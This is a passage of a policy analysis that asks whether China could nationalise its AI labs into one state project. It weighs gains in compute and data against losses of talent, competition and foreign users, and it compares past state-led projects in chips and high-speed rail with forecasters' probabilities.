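A single chain of command would resolve disputes that no one now has the authority to settle. The project's head could order the next large training run to use Huawei's chips, a hospital network to release its records for training, and a province to connect a data centre to the grid by spring. Nobody would have to persuade a founder or wait for two companies to agree a contract. The state owns the grid, the main telecoms networks and nearly all the nuclear plants. The Cairo Review notes that the agency in charge of central state enterprises is already pressing them to invest more in compute and support open-source work.

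State control might help most with data. Companies can train on largely the same public text, but records from state hospitals, factories, courts and laboratories are harder for them to get. National Data Group could supply some of these records without a merger, though it has not yet disclosed its projects or terms of access.

### What it would lose

The Cairo Review makes the main argument against a takeover. Beijing has more power than Washington to make companies cooperate, but "compulsion is not the same as frontier performance". A nationalised laboratory might fall behind even with first claim on state compute, because it could lose its best researchers, try new ideas more slowly or work mainly to satisfy its superiors. The article calls this a paradox of control. It identifies China's real danger as gradual over-steering, in which supervision grows so heavy that researchers and founders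 stop taking risks.

The travel curbs do not stop researchers from changing jobs within China, so a laboratory can still lose them. Beijing also wants to attract researchers from abroad. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* points out that Chinese researchers make up a significant share of the leading AI teams in the United States. Some might return for DeepSeek's reputation or a stake in a start-up, but few would do so to live in a guarded compound beside a nuclear plant.

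A merged project would also try fewer approaches. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along several lines, partly because of the limits on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) calls the competition among them brutal. This competition wastes money on duplicate models, as a 2023 article in The Diplomat complained. But when DeepSeek found a cheaper way to train, its rivals had to respond within weeks or lose customers. The head of a single project who had already committed the pooled chips to one design would have good reasons to ignore the cheaper method.

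Foreign users would probably leave too. Wing reports that Chinese open models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models, rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to a majority by mid-2026. Their share elsewhere is probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers care more about price than most users do. The Cairo Review suggests that these models also appeal to governments and companies that do not want Washington to be able to interrupt their access. A model would lose that advantage if a Chinese state project released it or withheld it.

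DeepSeek is already losing some customers to suspicion. Freedom Bunker reports that in October the US Department of Homeland Security published an order removing DeepSeek products from civilian federal agencies because they might send sensitive data to China. DeepSeek can at least reply that it is a private company, but a state project could not, and other governments might copy the American order.

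These losses would differ greatly between the four forms. A consortium would lose few researchers and hardly any foreign users, because the companies would go on as before, but it would also pool the fewest resources. A closed site would gain the most in chips and secrecy but lose the most in everything else. The private champion looks best in theory, since it would keep its team and brand while getting more chips, but the smaller laboratories that produced some of China's best ideas would lose out.

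### How earlier state-led projects turned out

Chinese officials have spent heavily on advanced technology for decades, with mixed results. The worst failures were in chipmaking. Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), in Wuhan, announced plans in 2017 to invest about 128 billion yuan and make chips nearly as advanced as those of the Taiwanese leader, TSMC. Its founders had no real experience in the industry, but they hired a famous former TSMC executive to run it. The money ran out in 2020. A district government took over the half-built site, and the company dismissed its staff the next year without having sold a chip. Similar ventures collapsed in other cities, including Nanjing and Chengdu.

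In July 2022 the party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, who ran the national chip fund, Lu Jun, who had headed the company managing the fund's money, and several of their colleagues. Around the same time, investigators detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a university-controlled chip group that had borrowed too much and gone through a court-led restructuring. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

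Memory chips went much better. In 2016 state investors backed three new memory makers. In 2018 the United States accused Fujian Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron and cut off its equipment, and Jinhua stopped production, but an American judge acquitted it in 2024. Yangtze Memory in Wuhan became one of the first companies to sell flash memory with more than 200 layers. CXMT in Hefei grew into the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers.

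High-speed rail is the great success. In 2004 the railway ministry, the country's only train buyer, let foreign manufacturers sell to China if they shared their technology with Chinese state factories. Bombardier of Canada, Kawasaki of Japan, Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France supplied designs. The first line built for 350 kilometres an hour opened in August 2008, and by the end of 2024 China had about 48,000 kilometres of high-speed track, more than the rest of the world combined.

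Corruption has occurred in successful projects as well as failed ones. Liu Zhijun, the railway minister who built the network, lost his post in 2011 and received a suspended death sentence in 2013. The chip fund whose managers were investigated had also financed Yangtze Memory, in which Unigroup was a leading shareholder. Corruption might do more damage in AI, because an official who steered chips to a favoured laboratory could justify the decision with a technical argument that few outsiders could check.

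An advocate of a single AI project can fairly cite HSMC's failure as an argument for central control. Local governments in Wuhan, Nanjing and Chengdu had each backed their own chip ventures with little supervision, and a strong central body might have quickly rejected HSMC.

The successes, however, relied on competition. The state paid for three memory companies, and two survived. The railway ministry bought four foreign designs and used two rival state train makers, which merged only in 2015, after the network was running. Both industries also had a finished foreign product to study and results that were easy to check, such as whether a train reached 350 kilometres an hour. Even with these advantages, a single state company can take a long time. Beijing created COMAC in 2008 to build an airliner and hoped to deliver it in 2016. The plane entered service in 2023, with engines from a French-American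 company.

If China were copying an existing American model, it would have a finished product to study, as with the train. No finished AGI exists to study, and developing it is where several competing teams would be most useful.

### How likely do forecasters think it is?

The only published forecast about China alone comes from Manifold, a website where people bet play money. In its market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, users gave a 13% chance in October 2025 that the party would nationalise AI research by the end of 2026. By February 2026 their estimate had fallen to 9%. No forecast for China alone seems to exist for any later year, and the other forecasts cover broader questions.

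| Question | Forecast | When | Who forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| China nationalises AI research by the end of 2026 | 13%, then 9% | October 2025, February 2026 | Manifold users |
| The United States or China publicly creates an AI "Manhattan Project" by the end of 2027 | 42% | April 2026 | Seven Manifold users |
| The US government controls an American AI company or project before 2029 | 23% | June 2026 | 58 Metaculus forecasters |
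| The group that builds the first AGI is part of a nationalised organisation, in any country | 12% | December 2024 | 69 Metaculus forecasters |

The highest estimate, from Manifold's question *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, is the least trustworthy. The question counts any single government project worth US$10 billion or more, the nationalisation of a large laboratory, or a forced merger. Either country qualifies, so an American project alone would be enough. Seven people betting play money put the chance at 8% by the end of 2026 and 77% by 2030. Their forecast also jumps from 8% to 42% in a single year, which would be odd even in a busy market.

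Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users build up track records, has the American question in the table but apparently no Chinese counterpart. Its question *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* is closer to the subject, but the 12% forecast combines the chance of a takeover with the chance that the nationalised group gets there first. Someone who expected a state takeover in China but did not expect a Chinese group to reach AGI first could still give a low number. The forecast also predates DeepSeek's R1.

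*AI 2027* is a weak forecast for this purpose. Kokotajlo and Lifland call its scenario roughly their single most likely path, and say their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. They give no probability for the Chinese state's takeover of the labs, and even the most likely path can be improbable as a whole when it has dozens of steps.

China specialists rarely give numerical estimates, and most who have written on the question expect something short of a takeover. The Cairo Review concludes that China "may be farther from formal nationalization than many U.S. analysts assume", though closer than the United States to steering its laboratories in practice. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the term "managed pluralism", which fits an industry in which the state keeps many firms in business and supervises all of them.

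Foreign observers have overestimated Chinese projects before. Qian writes that Americans who fear losing the race mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for usable capability. A forecaster making the same mistake would look at a national computing network, a new data company and a list of protected scientists and conclude that a single project already existed. The specialists could also be making the opposite mistake, because they are judging from a period when the companies were doing well and no crisis had tested Beijing's patience with them.
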